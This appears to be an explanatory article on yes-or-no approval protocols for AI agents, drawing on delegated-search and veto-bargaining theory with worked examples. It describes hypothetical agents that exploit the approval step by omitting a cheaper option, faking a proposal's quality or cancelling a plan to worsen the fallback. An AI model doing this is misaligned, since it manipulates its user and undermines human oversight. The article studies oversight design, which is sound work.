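# Propose-and-Accept Protocols for AI Agents: How a Yes-or-No Approval Step Shapes the Outcome

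## What a propose-and-accept protocol is

A propose-and-accept protocol is a rule for dividing a decision between an AI agent and the person it works for. The agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as writing software or making purchases, proposes an action, a plan or a deal. The person can only accept or reject it. If the person accepts, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it leaves things as they are, proposes something different, or gives up the task.

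Many products include an approval step. A coding agent asks before it deletes a file, and a shopping agent fills a basket and waits for the person to tap "buy". These actions require the person's consent, but how much control that gives them depends partly on things they cannot see. Developers and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

### The parts

A proposal is whatever the agent submits for approval, and the user is the person who accepts or rejects it. The fallback is what happens if the user says no and the two agree on nothing further. Economists studied the same arrangement between people and institutions long before AI agents existed. They call the agent the "proposer", the user the "principal" or "vetoer", and the fallback the "status quo" or "default".

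In each round, the agent searches for options, selects one, describes it and submits it to the user, who accepts or rejects it. The agent has already ruled out the other options it found, so a single-round protocol has only two possible outcomes: the proposal *x* if the user says yes, and the fallback *q* if the user says no.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user in Manchester asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a meeting on Monday morning, with two nights in a hotel and a limit of £700.

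The agent starts by searching a few travel sites. It finds 48 pairs of flights and 130 hotels, which make 6,240 possible packages. The user sees a message that the agent is looking at flights, but doesn't see the packages or a list of the sites the agent never searched.

Next, the agent selects a package. It discards the many that exceed the budget or arrive too late, but hundreds remain. The request doesn't determine which of these to choose, because the user gave a price limit and a deadline but didn't mention early starts, changes of plane or the distance from the hotel to the meeting. The agent has to weigh these factors based on the user's earlier trips, tendencies it acquired in training, or the order in which a travel site listed its results. The user sees none of this, though it determines most of what they end up with.

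The agent then describes its proposal as a Sunday departure at 06:10 with one change, a hotel five minutes from the meeting and a total of £640, and asks whether to book. All of this is accurate and fits the request, but the message omits that the fare is non-refundable. It also omits a direct flight on Sunday afternoon which, with a hotel twenty minutes away by tram, would have brought the total to £655. A user who would gladly pay £15 more to avoid the dawn start cannot tell from the message that this option exists.

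The user compares the package with the fallback, an evening of searching by hand while fares may rise. The dawn flight looks tolerable by comparison, so the user says yes and the agent pays. The agent never asked whether the user would have picked the afternoon flight instead, so the log records only that the user approved this trip.

If the user had said no, the agent would have learned only that this package was unacceptable. The user might have objected to the departure time, the change of plane, the hotel or the price, or might no longer have wanted to travel. An agent that guesses the problem was the price will offer something cheaper and perhaps even earlier, while one that guesses it was the departure time will offer the afternoon flight. The user also has to guess, because the screen doesn't show whether another offer will follow the next one.

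### What a designer can vary

Two agents can both ask for a yes or a no and still give their users very different amounts of control. The designer decides what the agent submits for approval, what the reply may contain, what the fallback is, and how many proposals the agent may make.

An agent may submit a single click for approval or a whole trip, and it may submit everything it does or only a fraction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. Approval appears at both the lowest level of autonomy and the second highest. At the lowest, the operator has to invoke the agent or approve its actions before it acts. At the second highest, the user is an "approver". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same scale to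 grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, describes an agent at this level as one that turns to the user only in specified risky situations. Somebody therefore has to decide which situations count as risky, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how an agent should detect consequential actions that the user did not specify beforehand.

A designer can let the user do more than say yes or no, such as give a reason, edit the proposal, or choose from several options. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) describe a default pattern for most commercial language models in which the system generates a response and the user accepts, edits or discards it. Editing makes a large difference in the Lisbon case, because the user can write "same budget, but leave after noon" in one message, whereas after a bare no the agent has to guess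 what to change.

The fallback is easy to overlook because it often goes unstated. For a coding agent, the fallback is usually that the command does not run. For the trip, it is an empty itinerary, but the designer could have the agent hold a refundable fare for a day before asking. The user could then turn down the dawn flight without losing much. A poor fallback makes mediocre proposals acceptable, which creates what economists call proposer power, the advantage of choosing which option goes to the vote.

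If an agent may make only one offer, the user just has to compare it with the fallback. Once further offers are possible, the user has to compare the current offer with whatever might come next, and may refuse the £640 package as a first offer even if they would accept it as a last one.

### The forms in use

Most propose-and-accept protocols that users encounter take one of four forms. The forms differ mainly in how much the user approves at once and how late in the task the agent asks for approval.

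| Form | What the user approves | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One action, just before it runs | Sending the user's passport number to a travel site |
| Plan approval | A whole course of action, before it starts | Search flights, then hotels near the meeting, then book within £700 |
| Consent to a final deal | Terms that the agent has reached with another party | A room rate that the agent has bargained for with the hotel |
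| Confirmation of a purchase | A payment, at the end of the task | A charge of £640 to the user's card |

Permission prompts are most familiar from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. One programming task can involve many such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve.

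A common remedy is to ask less often. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that sorts each action before any human sees it. Rules that forbid dangerous actions apply first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions apply next, and a person reviews only the actions that neither set covers. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. With such a gate, the travel agent could read fare pages freely, could not send the passport number to an unknown site, and would have to ask the user about the payment. Whoever wrote the rules has therefore already decided everything except the actions that reach the user. Huang and Zhou note that sorting errors can either block safe actions and irritate users or let dangerous actions through.

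In plan approval, the user accepts or rejects a plan before the agent starts work. Claude Code also has a planning mode, which Zhu and colleagues list beside a mode that asks before each edit and one that edits automatically. Plan approval suits agents that separate planning from execution. In the "plan-and-execute" pattern that Huang and Zhou describe, one component breaks the task into subtasks and others carry them out, so a user can read the complete plan before any work begins. The weakness is that the user decides before the agent has found anything. A user who approves "search flights, then book within £700" has agreed to a budget and an order of work without seeing any flights.

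When an agent negotiates a deal, it may need a yes from the other party as well as from its user. Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment on a small version of this with 243 participants, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. On each turn one player offered a trade, for instance seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. In one version of the game, an AI "Advisor" recommended an offer. The player could follow the recommendation or not, and the resulting offer still needed the other players' approval. A second version moved the player's approval step, with a "Coach" commenting on offers the player had drafted. A third removed that step, with a "Delegate" making the offers itself.

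Purchase confirmation comes last, after the agent has chosen the flight, the hotel and the seller. The screen shows an item and a price. Rejecting the purchase at this point costs little money, but it wastes the search unless the agent is prepared to try again.

### Earlier versions

Propose-and-accept protocols are older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It contains a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite. At level four, the computer selects an action and the human decides whether to perform it. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, the computer announces an action early enough for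 the human to stop it, and otherwise carries it out. If a distracted operator doesn't respond, the action is therefore blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

A later standard turned the exchange into a set of messages between programs. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA (2002), wrote specifications so that software agents from different makers could work together. Its Propose Interaction Protocol became a standard on 3 December 2002. One agent, the initiator, sends a "propose" message stating that it will perform some action if the other agent, the participant, agrees. The participant answers with "accept-proposal" or "reject-proposal". After an acceptance, the initiator normally performs the action and reports back.

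FIPA also standardised a Request protocol, in which the initiator defines the action it wants done and asks the participant to perform it. In a proposal, the party that will do the work defines the action, and the other side only consents. A user who asks for a trip to Lisbon begins with a request, but the agent then defines the action when it proposes the £640 package.

Under the FIPA standard, either side may answer any message with "not-understood", which can end the exchange and cancel any commitments made in it. A strict yes-or-no prompt in a present-day agent lacks this option, so a user who doesn't understand a command must still approve or refuse it. The standard also covers only one proposal and one reply. It doesn't define what happens after a rejection or provide for a second offer, and FIPA warned that real applications would almost certainly have to add to the pattern.

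### Four views of the approval step

People who build and study these protocols hold four different views of what the yes or no achieves.

- The right to refuse is enough, on the view that developers rely on when they make a confirmation step their main safeguard, because a user who understands the proposal can always turn down anything worse than the fallback.
- Political economists who study agenda-setting hold that whoever proposes largely decides, because the user can choose only between the fallback and an option that somebody else picked.
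- Approving each action no longer works, in the view that Anthropic defends in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, because people let through dangerous commands that an automated check would have blocked.
- Researchers who study how machines learn people's preferences object that a yes or a no tells the agent too little, because it shows whether one option passed and leaves open what the user would have liked better.

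## The view that the right to refuse is enough

The right to refuse anything worse than the fallback is weak protection by itself. An agent with its own preferences can keep offering options that barely beat the fallback, and the user will have reason to accept each one. The best argument for a simple yes-or-no step is the stronger claim that users who decide in advance how good a proposal must be can get much of what they would have found by searching themselves.

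Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) proved a version of this claim in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. They asked how much a person loses by delegating a search to someone with different interests while keeping only the power to accept or reject the result. In one of their examples, merging companies study many ways to structure the deal and propose one. The regulator can approve or block it but doesn't see the others.

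### The threshold rule

In their model, an agent draws *n* options at random from a distribution that the user knows. Each option has a nonnegative value *x* to the user and *y* to the agent. The fallback is worth zero to both, so *x* measures how much better an option is for the user than no deal. The agent sees both values for all *n* options and shows the user one option. The user learns that option's *x* but nothing about the other options.

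Before the search starts, the user announces a threshold rule, which accepts any proposal for which *x* is at least some number θ and rejects all others. The agent gets nothing if its proposal is rejected, so it proposes the acceptable option it ranks highest.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg compared the result with the best of the same *n* options, which is what the user would get by searching alone. They proved that there is always a threshold that gives the user at least half of that value on average, whatever the agent wants. To find it, the user needs to know *n* and the distribution of *x*, but nothing about *y*.

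If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the user's, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the user can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent, it rises to about 74.5% when *n* is large. The user then sets a higher threshold for proposals that benefit the agent more. For example, a traveler who could see a travel agent's commission on each hotel would accept a high-commission hotel only if it was exceptionally good.

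Kleinberg and Kleinberg showed that a richer exchange, such as a ranked list or a full report of what the agent found, can't do better than a yes-or-no approval step. If a procedure uses a fixed rule to turn the agent's message into a choice, the user can instead list every option the rule could choose and announce that any proposal on the list will be approved. The agent will then propose the option it would have steered the longer procedure towards, so the outcome is the same. This is a strong argument for a simple yes or no, but it assumes that the agent already knows which options the user would accept. An agent that is unsure what the user wants could still learn something from a fuller reply.

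### Why the guarantee is a half

The proof uses an older result about gambling. A gambler sees *n* random prizes one at a time and must either take the current prize and stop or let it go for good. A prophet who knew all the prizes in advance would take the largest. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet. Mathematicians call results of this kind prophet inequalities.

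The agent proposes the option it likes best among those that meet the threshold. A gambler who saw the options in the agent's order of preference, starting with its favorite, would take the same one. The agent's preferences therefore only determine the order in which the options arrive. Samuel-Cahn's result holds for every order, so it also covers an agent whose interests are directly opposed to the user's.

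To prove this, set θ so that the best option exceeds it exactly half of the time, and let *S* be the average total amount by which the options exceed θ. The best option can't be worth more than θ plus all of these excesses, so a user who searches alone gets at most θ + *S* on average.

Under the threshold rule, at least one option passes half of the time, and the user then gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2. The user also gets part of the excess, because when only one option passes, the agent must propose it and the user receives its full value. For any given option, the chance that none of the others passes is at least a half. If the options are independent, that chance doesn't depend on the option's own value, so the excess contributes at least *S*/2. The user's average is therefore at least (θ + *S*)/2, which is half of the most that searching alone could yield.

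An example with two options shows why no rule can guarantee the user more than about half of what they would get if they saw every option. Suppose one option is always worth 1, while the other is a long shot that is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise worth nothing. The agent prefers the safe one. A user who saw both would average 1.99. If the rule allows the safe option, the agent always proposes it and the user gets 1. If the rule excludes it, the user depends on the long shot, which is also worth 1 on average. The user would like to refuse the safe option only when the long shot is worth 100, but never finds out when it is. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) found that accepting some proposals only with a certain probability helps in particular cases but leaves the worst case at a half.

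### An example with ten options

Most cases are better for the user than the worst case. Suppose the agent finds ten options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the user. The agent prefers acceptance to refusal, but it ranks the options in the reverse of the user's order. If the user accepts anything better than the fallback, the agent proposes the worst of the ten, which is worth 1/11 on average (about 0.09). A user who searched alone would take the best, which is worth 10/11 on average (about 0.91).

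Now suppose the user accepts only proposals worth at least 0.79. The probability that all ten options fall short is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9.5%, so the agent has something acceptable to propose about 90.5% of the time. If every accepted proposal were worth exactly 0.79, the user would average just over 0.71. The acceptable option worth least to the user is usually worth somewhat more than 0.79, so the actual average is about 0.78.

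The threshold matters a great deal, as repeating the calculation with other values shows. The last column gives results for an agent whose preferences are unrelated to the user's, instead of a hostile agent.

| Threshold | Chance that an option passes | User's average, agent's ranking reversed | User's average, agent's ranking unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
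| 0.64 | 99% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 0.79 | 91% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.933 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The proof uses a threshold of 0.933, which the best option exceeds half of the time. This threshold delivers slightly more than half of 0.91, as guaranteed, but leaves the user with nothing in half of all searches. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) proves the same guarantee in a different way. It sets the threshold equal to the options' total expected excess over it, which here gives 0.64, a much less strict rule.

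The table also shows that the right to refuse achieves little by itself. The user has the same veto over the hostile agent's proposals in every row, but the user's average ranges from 0.09 to 0.78 depending on what the user has committed to refuse.

### Proposals made of several parts

Many proposals are bundles, such as a flight and a hotel for a trip to Lisbon. Abdi and colleagues proved that the guarantee of one half still holds for bundles if a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values and the limits on which items can be combined form what mathematicians call a matroid. "At most three items" and "one flight and one hotel" are both limits of this kind. The best earlier guarantee for such bundles was a quarter.

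The rule now needs more than a minimum value for each item. In one of their examples, the agent may choose any two of three items. Two are safe and worth 1 each to the user, and the third has a one-in-four chance of being worth 12 and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent prefers the safe items, so it picks both and the user gets 2. If the user accepts at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and the user's average rises to 4. A user who knew every item's value and chose directly would average 4.75.

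A budget makes the problem harder because an expensive flight leaves less money for the hotel. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026), by the same researchers, covers limits of this kind. It gives an acceptance rule that guarantees just over 41% of the ideal, up from a previous best of about 11%, and proves that no rule can guarantee as much as 48.2%. The rule is complicated to compute, but a user who sets a single threshold for the total value of the bundle is still guaranteed 30%.

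These results hold only if the agent gains something from every item it adds. An agent that gains nothing from approval has no reason to propose anything, and if it proposes nothing, no threshold helps the user.

### Choosing a threshold and keeping to it

The user can't choose a sensible threshold without a rough idea of how hard the agent searched. Kleinberg and Kleinberg concluded that knowing the agent's effort matters more than knowing what it stands to gain. In the Lisbon case, the user never learned that the agent had found 6,240 possible packages.

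Suppose the user keeps the threshold of 0.79 but the hostile agent has looked at only three options. About half of the searches then end in a refusal, and the user averages 0.45, compared with 0.75 for searching alone. If the agent has looked at a hundred options, nearly every search succeeds, but the user averages only 0.80. A threshold of about 0.95 would have given the user an average of 0.95.

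The user also has to know roughly what the options are likely to be worth. If none were worth more than 0.5, a threshold of 0.79 would reject everything. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, note that with a single agent, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the ideal unless the user knows something about the distribution of option values. They also describe work from 2024 on users who deal with the same agent repeatedly and estimate the distribution as they go. That approach might suit someone who books a trip every week, but it helps little with an unfamiliar task.

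An agent may also search less than the user would like because searching is costly for it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg analyzed this case separately, with a model in which both sides know the options and what each is worth, but the agent incurs a cost to check whether an option is feasible. The user then needs to set the threshold on an adjusted value, *x* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of checking the option and *p* is its chance of being feasible. The user again gets at least half of what an ideal search would yield after costs. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

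Then the user has to keep to the rule, even when an exception is tempting. Suppose the threshold is 0.79 and the agent proposes something worth 0.60. Refusing leaves the user with the fallback, which is worth nothing. An agent that expects exceptions, though, has no reason to respect the threshold. If it expects the user to accept anything better than the fallback, it goes back to proposing the worst option, and the average drops to 0.09. Software can help by automatically rejecting proposals that break a rule it can check, such as a price limit. Keeping to the threshold is harder when the agent can follow each refusal with another offer.

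### When quality is hard to judge

Everything so far assumes that the user can tell what a proposal is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi defend this assumption by noting that many proposals come with evidence that is easy to check, such as a job applicant's CV. Code that passes a good set of tests may be nearly as easy to check. A hotel is harder to assess before arrival, and approval fatigue makes users less likely to check at all. If a hostile agent can make any option in the ten-option example look as if it were worth 0.79, it will propose the worst one, and the threshold won't protect the user.

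*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a user who knows how strongly the agent is biased towards each option but can't verify quality at all, and can only rule options in or out beforehand. Suppose there are ten options, each worth 1 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise 0, and the agent's biases are so strong that it always picks the same permitted option. The user would get about 0.65 on average by searching alone, but only 0.10 from the agent's choice, whichever options the user permits. With *n* options instead of ten, the user gets roughly 1/*n*, so the guarantee of one half disappears.

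Simple limits can still be useful. In one example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues, a firm lets an operator choose a new machine. The operator knows which machines are good but doesn't pay for them, so the firm sets a budget. Khodabakhsh and colleagues proved that, when the values of the options are independent, excluding all options above some level of bias yields at least a third of what the best possible list of permitted options would. The £700 limit on the Lisbon trip works the same way. It restrains an agent that favours expensive hotels, but it doesn't make the agent pick a good hotel at a given price. That third is also measured against a lower benchmark than before, since even the best list may be far worse than searching alone, as in the example with ten options.

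The user can often judge quality, but only with effort. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) modelled an agent that may lie about an option and a user who must pay to check. They proved that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the ideal, because the cost of checking can use up most of the gain. They then looked for rules that do well compared with the best any user could achieve under the same costs.

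A user who ignores the agent may have to pay for dozens of inspections to find the one good option that the agent could have pointed out, but always inspecting the agent's proposal works badly when inspection is very expensive. A more reliable approach is to work out in advance which of two plans has the higher expected value: inspecting the agent's proposal and accepting it only if it meets a threshold, or taking the option that looks best on average without inspecting anything. If consulting the agent is free, the better plan yields at least a third of the best achievable result.

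The better of two plans, taking the most promising option unchecked or inspecting the agent's proposal, yields at least a third of what any rule can. Let *A* be the expected value of the most promising option, taken unchecked, and let *B* be the expected value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it. No rule can yield more than *A* + *B*. The first plan yields *A*, and the second yields at least *B*/2. If the better plan yields *M*, then *A* is at most *M* and *B* is at most 2*M*, so *A* + *B* is at most 3*M*.

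In the ten-option example, if checking a proposal reduces the value the user gets by 0.1, the threshold of 0.79 still leaves about 0.69. If checking reduces it by about 0.31, the user would do just as well to ignore the agent and pick one of the ten options at random. A careful approval step is therefore worth having only while the burden of careful review is small relative to the stakes.

### Several agents competing for a yes

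A user who can't choose a good threshold may be able to rely on competition between agents. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies a setting where several agents each propose one option, the user picks the best, and only the winning agent gains anything. If the agents can see one another's options, the agent with the best option has to beat whatever its strongest rival could offer. The user therefore gets an option at least as good as the best one held by the second-best agent, without setting a threshold or knowing the distribution.

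If two hostile agents hold five of the ten options each, the user averages at least 0.76, nearly as much as with the threshold of 0.79 and a single agent. With five agents holding two options each, the figure is about 0.81.

The protection depends on how evenly matched the agents are and what they know about each other. If one agent holds all the good options, it faces no real competition from the others. When agents can't see their rivals' options and their interests strongly conflict with the user's, each may prefer a small chance of winning with its favourite option to a large chance of winning with one that the user likes. Hajiaghayi and colleagues constructed cases of this kind in which the user loses almost everything.

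A threshold removes much of this risk. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) studies *k* agents with equivalent sets of options who can't see what the others have found. With a suitable threshold, the user's share of the ideal approaches 100% as *k* grows, and the shortfall is at most of the order of (ln *k*)/*k*. The same result holds for agents that try only to make the outcome as bad as possible for the user while keeping some chance of winning, so competition explains little of the gain. With many agents, the user can set a high threshold and still expect somebody to meet it. An agent that has found one excellent option will rarely have a second, worse one that also passes, so it usually has to propose the excellent option or nothing. If a single agent holds everything of value, the guarantee falls back to half of the ideal.

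Developers can easily run several copies of a model, so evenly matched agents are easier to arrange in software than among people. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with language models. Several models each drafted a set of answers to a reasoning problem and submitted one. Another model, standing in for the user, ranked the submissions, and the agents adjusted their choices over repeated rounds. The method outperformed both single models and other ways of combining several models' answers. However, each agent preferred the answer it produced most often, and the theory behind the method assumes that such preferences don't conflict with the user's. The experiment supports using several comparable agents, but it did not test agents that gain from steering the user towards a worse option.

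## The view that whoever proposes largely decides

A user who hasn't fixed a threshold in advance, or can't keep to one, can compare a proposal only with the fallback. Political economists have studied this position since the 1970s and concluded that whoever writes the proposal can take most of the benefit of an agreement, even though the other party is free to refuse.

The standard model grew out of votes on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes a school board or public agency that puts a single budget to the voters. If they reject it, a sum set by law applies instead. Romer and Rosenthal argued that voters who want a smaller budget can't hold out for one, because nobody competes with the agency to write the proposal. Earlier theory had predicted that the vote would produce the budget the median voter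 likes best, because rival candidates would compete to offer it.

### One offer on a line

Suppose an agent is renewing a user's cloud-storage plan. The possible plans range from 0, the user's present allowance, to 100, the largest plan on sale. Bigger plans cost more. The user's ideal point is 30, and the user likes a plan less the further it is from 30 in either direction. The agent's ideal point is 100, perhaps because the company that runs it earns a commission. If the user says no, the user keeps the present allowance, so the fallback is 0. The agent knows all this and makes one offer.

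The fallback is 30 points below the user's ideal, so the user will accept any plan within 30 points of that ideal, which means anything from 0 to 60. The agent proposes 60, which is as far from the ideal as the fallback is, so the user accepts and gains nothing. The user would have preferred any plan between 0 and 60 to either the fallback or the agent's proposal, but the agent never proposed one.

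More generally, if the user's ideal point is *v* and the fallback *q* lies below it, the user accepts anything from *q* to 2*v* − *q*. The agent proposes 2*v* − *q*, or its own ideal point if that is lower. An agent whose ideal was 40 would propose 40, which leaves the user 10 points from their ideal instead of 30. The user gains nothing over the fallback only when the agent's ideal point is at or above 2*v* − *q*.

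### How the fallback sets the agent's power

The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the user rejects the proposal. Suppose the old contract is about to lapse and the provider will move the user to a smaller plan at −20. The user will then accept any proposal up to 80. If the provider instead gives existing customers a free upgrade to 20, the user will accept nothing above 40.

| Fallback | Plans the user accepts | Agent's proposal | Distance from the user's ideal |
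|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 to 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 to 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 to 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | Only 30 | 30 | 0 |

Neither the user's preferences nor the agent's change from row to row. Each one-point improvement in the fallback lowers the proposal by one point, and the agent has no power left when the fallback reaches 30. The agent gets its own ideal of 100 once the fallback drops to −40.

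Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But when the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge that every voter considers too expensive.

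Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school districts, which could raise an amount each year without a vote, based on their 1916 spending plus 6% a year. This fallback was close to zero for districts with a low base, and exactly zero for many. If proposers have the power the model gives them, districts with low fallbacks should now spend more than similar districts that spent generously in 1916, but if competition decides the outcome, the 1916 figure shouldn't matter. They were still preparing the statistical work when they published the prediction.

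One seemingly perverse consequence is that voters can be better off when the agency may levy some tax without asking them, because a refusal then no longer leaves them with no service at all. In the storage example, a user who lets the agent upgrade to 20 without approval ends up at 40. A user who insists on approving every upgrade ends up at 60, because the agent can exploit the fact that refusing would leave the user worse off.

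In the 1978 model, the law sets the fallback and the agency can't change it. Software agents may not face that limit. If an agent cancels the old storage plan before proposing a new one, it moves the fallback from 0 to −20 and can then get 80 approved. It may do this unintentionally, simply because it does the work in that order. A designer who wants to protect the user should therefore require approval for steps that make refusal worse for the user, even when those steps look like routine preparation.

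### When the agent doesn't know what the user wants

An offer of 60 fails if the agent has even slightly overestimated the user's ideal point. A user whose ideal point is 29, for example, will refuse it, and the agent gets nothing. The 1978 model avoids this problem by assuming that the proposer knows everyone's preferences. Romer and Rosenthal later studied a proposer who is unsure who will vote, in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

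In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) studied the more general case, in which the proposer doesn't know the other party's ideal point. They asked which arrangement would serve the proposer best, rather than assuming a single offer. They found that the proposer should often offer a menu, from which the other party picks one option or none. Sometimes the best menu contains every option between the fallback and the proposer's ideal.

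Suppose the agent believes that the user's ideal point lies between 0 and 100, with the likelihood highest at 0 and falling in a straight line to zero at 100. The agent aims for the largest plan it can get on average. The table compares three strategies.

| What the agent offers | Chance the user accepts | Average outcome | User's average distance from their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100 | 25% | 25 | 25 |
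| Only 67, the best single offer | 44% | 30 | 16 |
| Every plan from 0 to 100 | Always finds a suitable plan | 33 | 0 |

The full menu is best for the agent, and it also gives every user exactly what they want. If the agent removed the plans between 40 and 60, users with ideal points from 40 to 50 would drop to 40, and those from 50 to 60 would move up to 60. Because lower ideal points are more common, more users would drop than rise, so the average would fall. The same reasoning applies to any other gap.

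This is the most favorable result for users in the theory of proposals, because the agent gives up most of its power out of self-interest, but it depends on what the agent believes. If high ideal points are more likely than low ones and the agent cares only about the average outcome, it does best by offering only 100. If the likelihood has a single peak in the middle, the best menu usually leaves out the smaller plans and runs from some cut-off up to 100. An agent that strongly dislikes risk offers the full menu in all these cases, because avoiding a refusal matters more to it than getting a larger plan.

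The full menu also requires that some users want no change. If the agent knows that every user wants at least 20, it can safely remove every plan below 40, since every user would take 40 over the fallback of 0.

Kartik and colleagues concluded that a salesperson on commission should show fewer products to wealthier customers, who are more likely to want the expensive ones anyway. In general, the more closely the user's likely tastes match the agent's, the less choice the user gets. The agent offers choice to avoid a veto, and a user with similar tastes is unlikely to veto. This reverses a familiar rule about delegation, in which people give more freedom to those who share their aims.

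Information about the user has a similar effect. When the agent is nearly certain that the user's ideal point is 45, the lowest option on its menu rises towards 90, which is what it would propose if it knew the ideal point for certain. Kartik and colleagues also considered customers who can choose what to reveal about themselves. Every type of customer does at least as well when nobody reveals anything as when everyone reveals everything. An assistant that remembers years of purchases can find better options, but if its aims differ from the user's, it can also use that memory to judge how far a proposal can depart from what the user wants and still be accepted.

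A menu helps the user only if its options differ substantially. If an agent offers plans at 58, 60 and 62, a user whose ideal is 30 will take 58 and be hardly better off than with the single offer. The theory also assumes that the agent won't make another offer after a refusal.

### Choosing the default

If the fallback determines so much, the user or the designer may want to choose it deliberately. In the examples so far, the user knows what they want, so the best fallback is the option closest to it. This advice has limited use, because a user who could set the fallback to 30 wouldn't need a proposal.

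The problem changes when the agent knows something the user needs to know. Suppose the right amount of storage depends on how much data the user will produce next year, which the agent can predict and the user can't. For this case, Mylovanov (2004) proved in *Veto-Based Delegation* that a yes-or-no step with a well-chosen default can reproduce the outcome of any other fixed rule for using the agent's knowledge, provided the rule involves no payments or random choices. The result holds under a condition described below.

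Suppose the right plan is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agent always wants 10 points more than the user needs. The user's best policy is to let the agent choose freely up to a cap of 90. The user can get the same result from an approval step by setting the default, the plan that takes effect after a refusal, at 90. If the agent proposes 60, the user can work out that the right plan is 50. The proposal is 10 points too high, but refusing it would lead to 90, so the user approves. The agent gains nothing by proposing more than 90, because the user would refuse and the default of 90 would take effect.

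A moderate default works worse. If the default were 50, the user would refuse the proposal of 60 and get exactly the right plan. The agent would foresee this and stop making proposals that reveal what it knows. An extreme default prevents this by giving the user no reason to refuse. The less biased the agent is, the more extreme the default should be, with 90 for a bias of 10 and 70 for a bias of 30.

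With the default at 90, the plan is 9 points from the right one on average. It would be 10 points off if the user let the agent decide everything, and 25 points off if the user ignored the agent and always picked 50. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the agent's knowledge, and the power to refuse adds one point. Approval can even be harmful if the default is badly chosen. Mylovanov restates a result by the economist Wouter Dessein which implies that, with the default fixed at 40, the user should give up the veto if the agent's bias is 20 points or less.

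The condition on Mylovanov's result rules out agents that propose too much when little is needed and too little when a lot is needed. If an agent pulls every choice towards the middle in this way, no default can produce some outcomes. Also, in practice, few people would accept a product that puts them on a plan of 90 whenever they say no.

### Refusing some proposals at random

Some agents want the same thing whatever the facts are. A salesperson on commission may prefer the premium plan for every customer, so customers can't tell from the proposal whether they need it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2025) showed that a user with a veto can still get useful information from such an agent by committing to refuse some proposals at random.

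Their example concerns a political adviser, but the numbers also fit the storage plan. The user needs either the basic or the premium plan, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The right plan is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth -3, and keeping the present plan is worth 0. The agent gets 1 from the basic plan, 2 from the premium plan and nothing if the user refuses. A user who guesses loses 1 on average, so without the agent's information the user should refuse both plans.

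Now suppose the user announces that they will always approve the basic plan but will approve the premium plan only half the time. The agent expects to earn 1 from either proposal, so it has no reason to lie. If it then proposes the plan the user needs, the user averages 3/4. Hu and Lei proved that no other arrangement does better in this example. More generally, they showed that some rule of this form is best whenever the agent's preferences don't depend on the facts and the user is more averse to risk than the agent when comparing the new options.

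The veto is worthwhile in this setting, but it requires the user to reject the premium plan half of the times they need it, even though they know it is the right choice. Few people would stick to this rule, though software could apply it for them. The method also stops being worthwhile when the fallback is too bad for the user, or when the agent's favourite option is usually the right one.

### An agent without motives

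In all these models, the proposer has something to gain. A natural objection is that a language model earns no commission and has no stake in the size of a storage plan, so it has no reason to push a user from 30 to 60.

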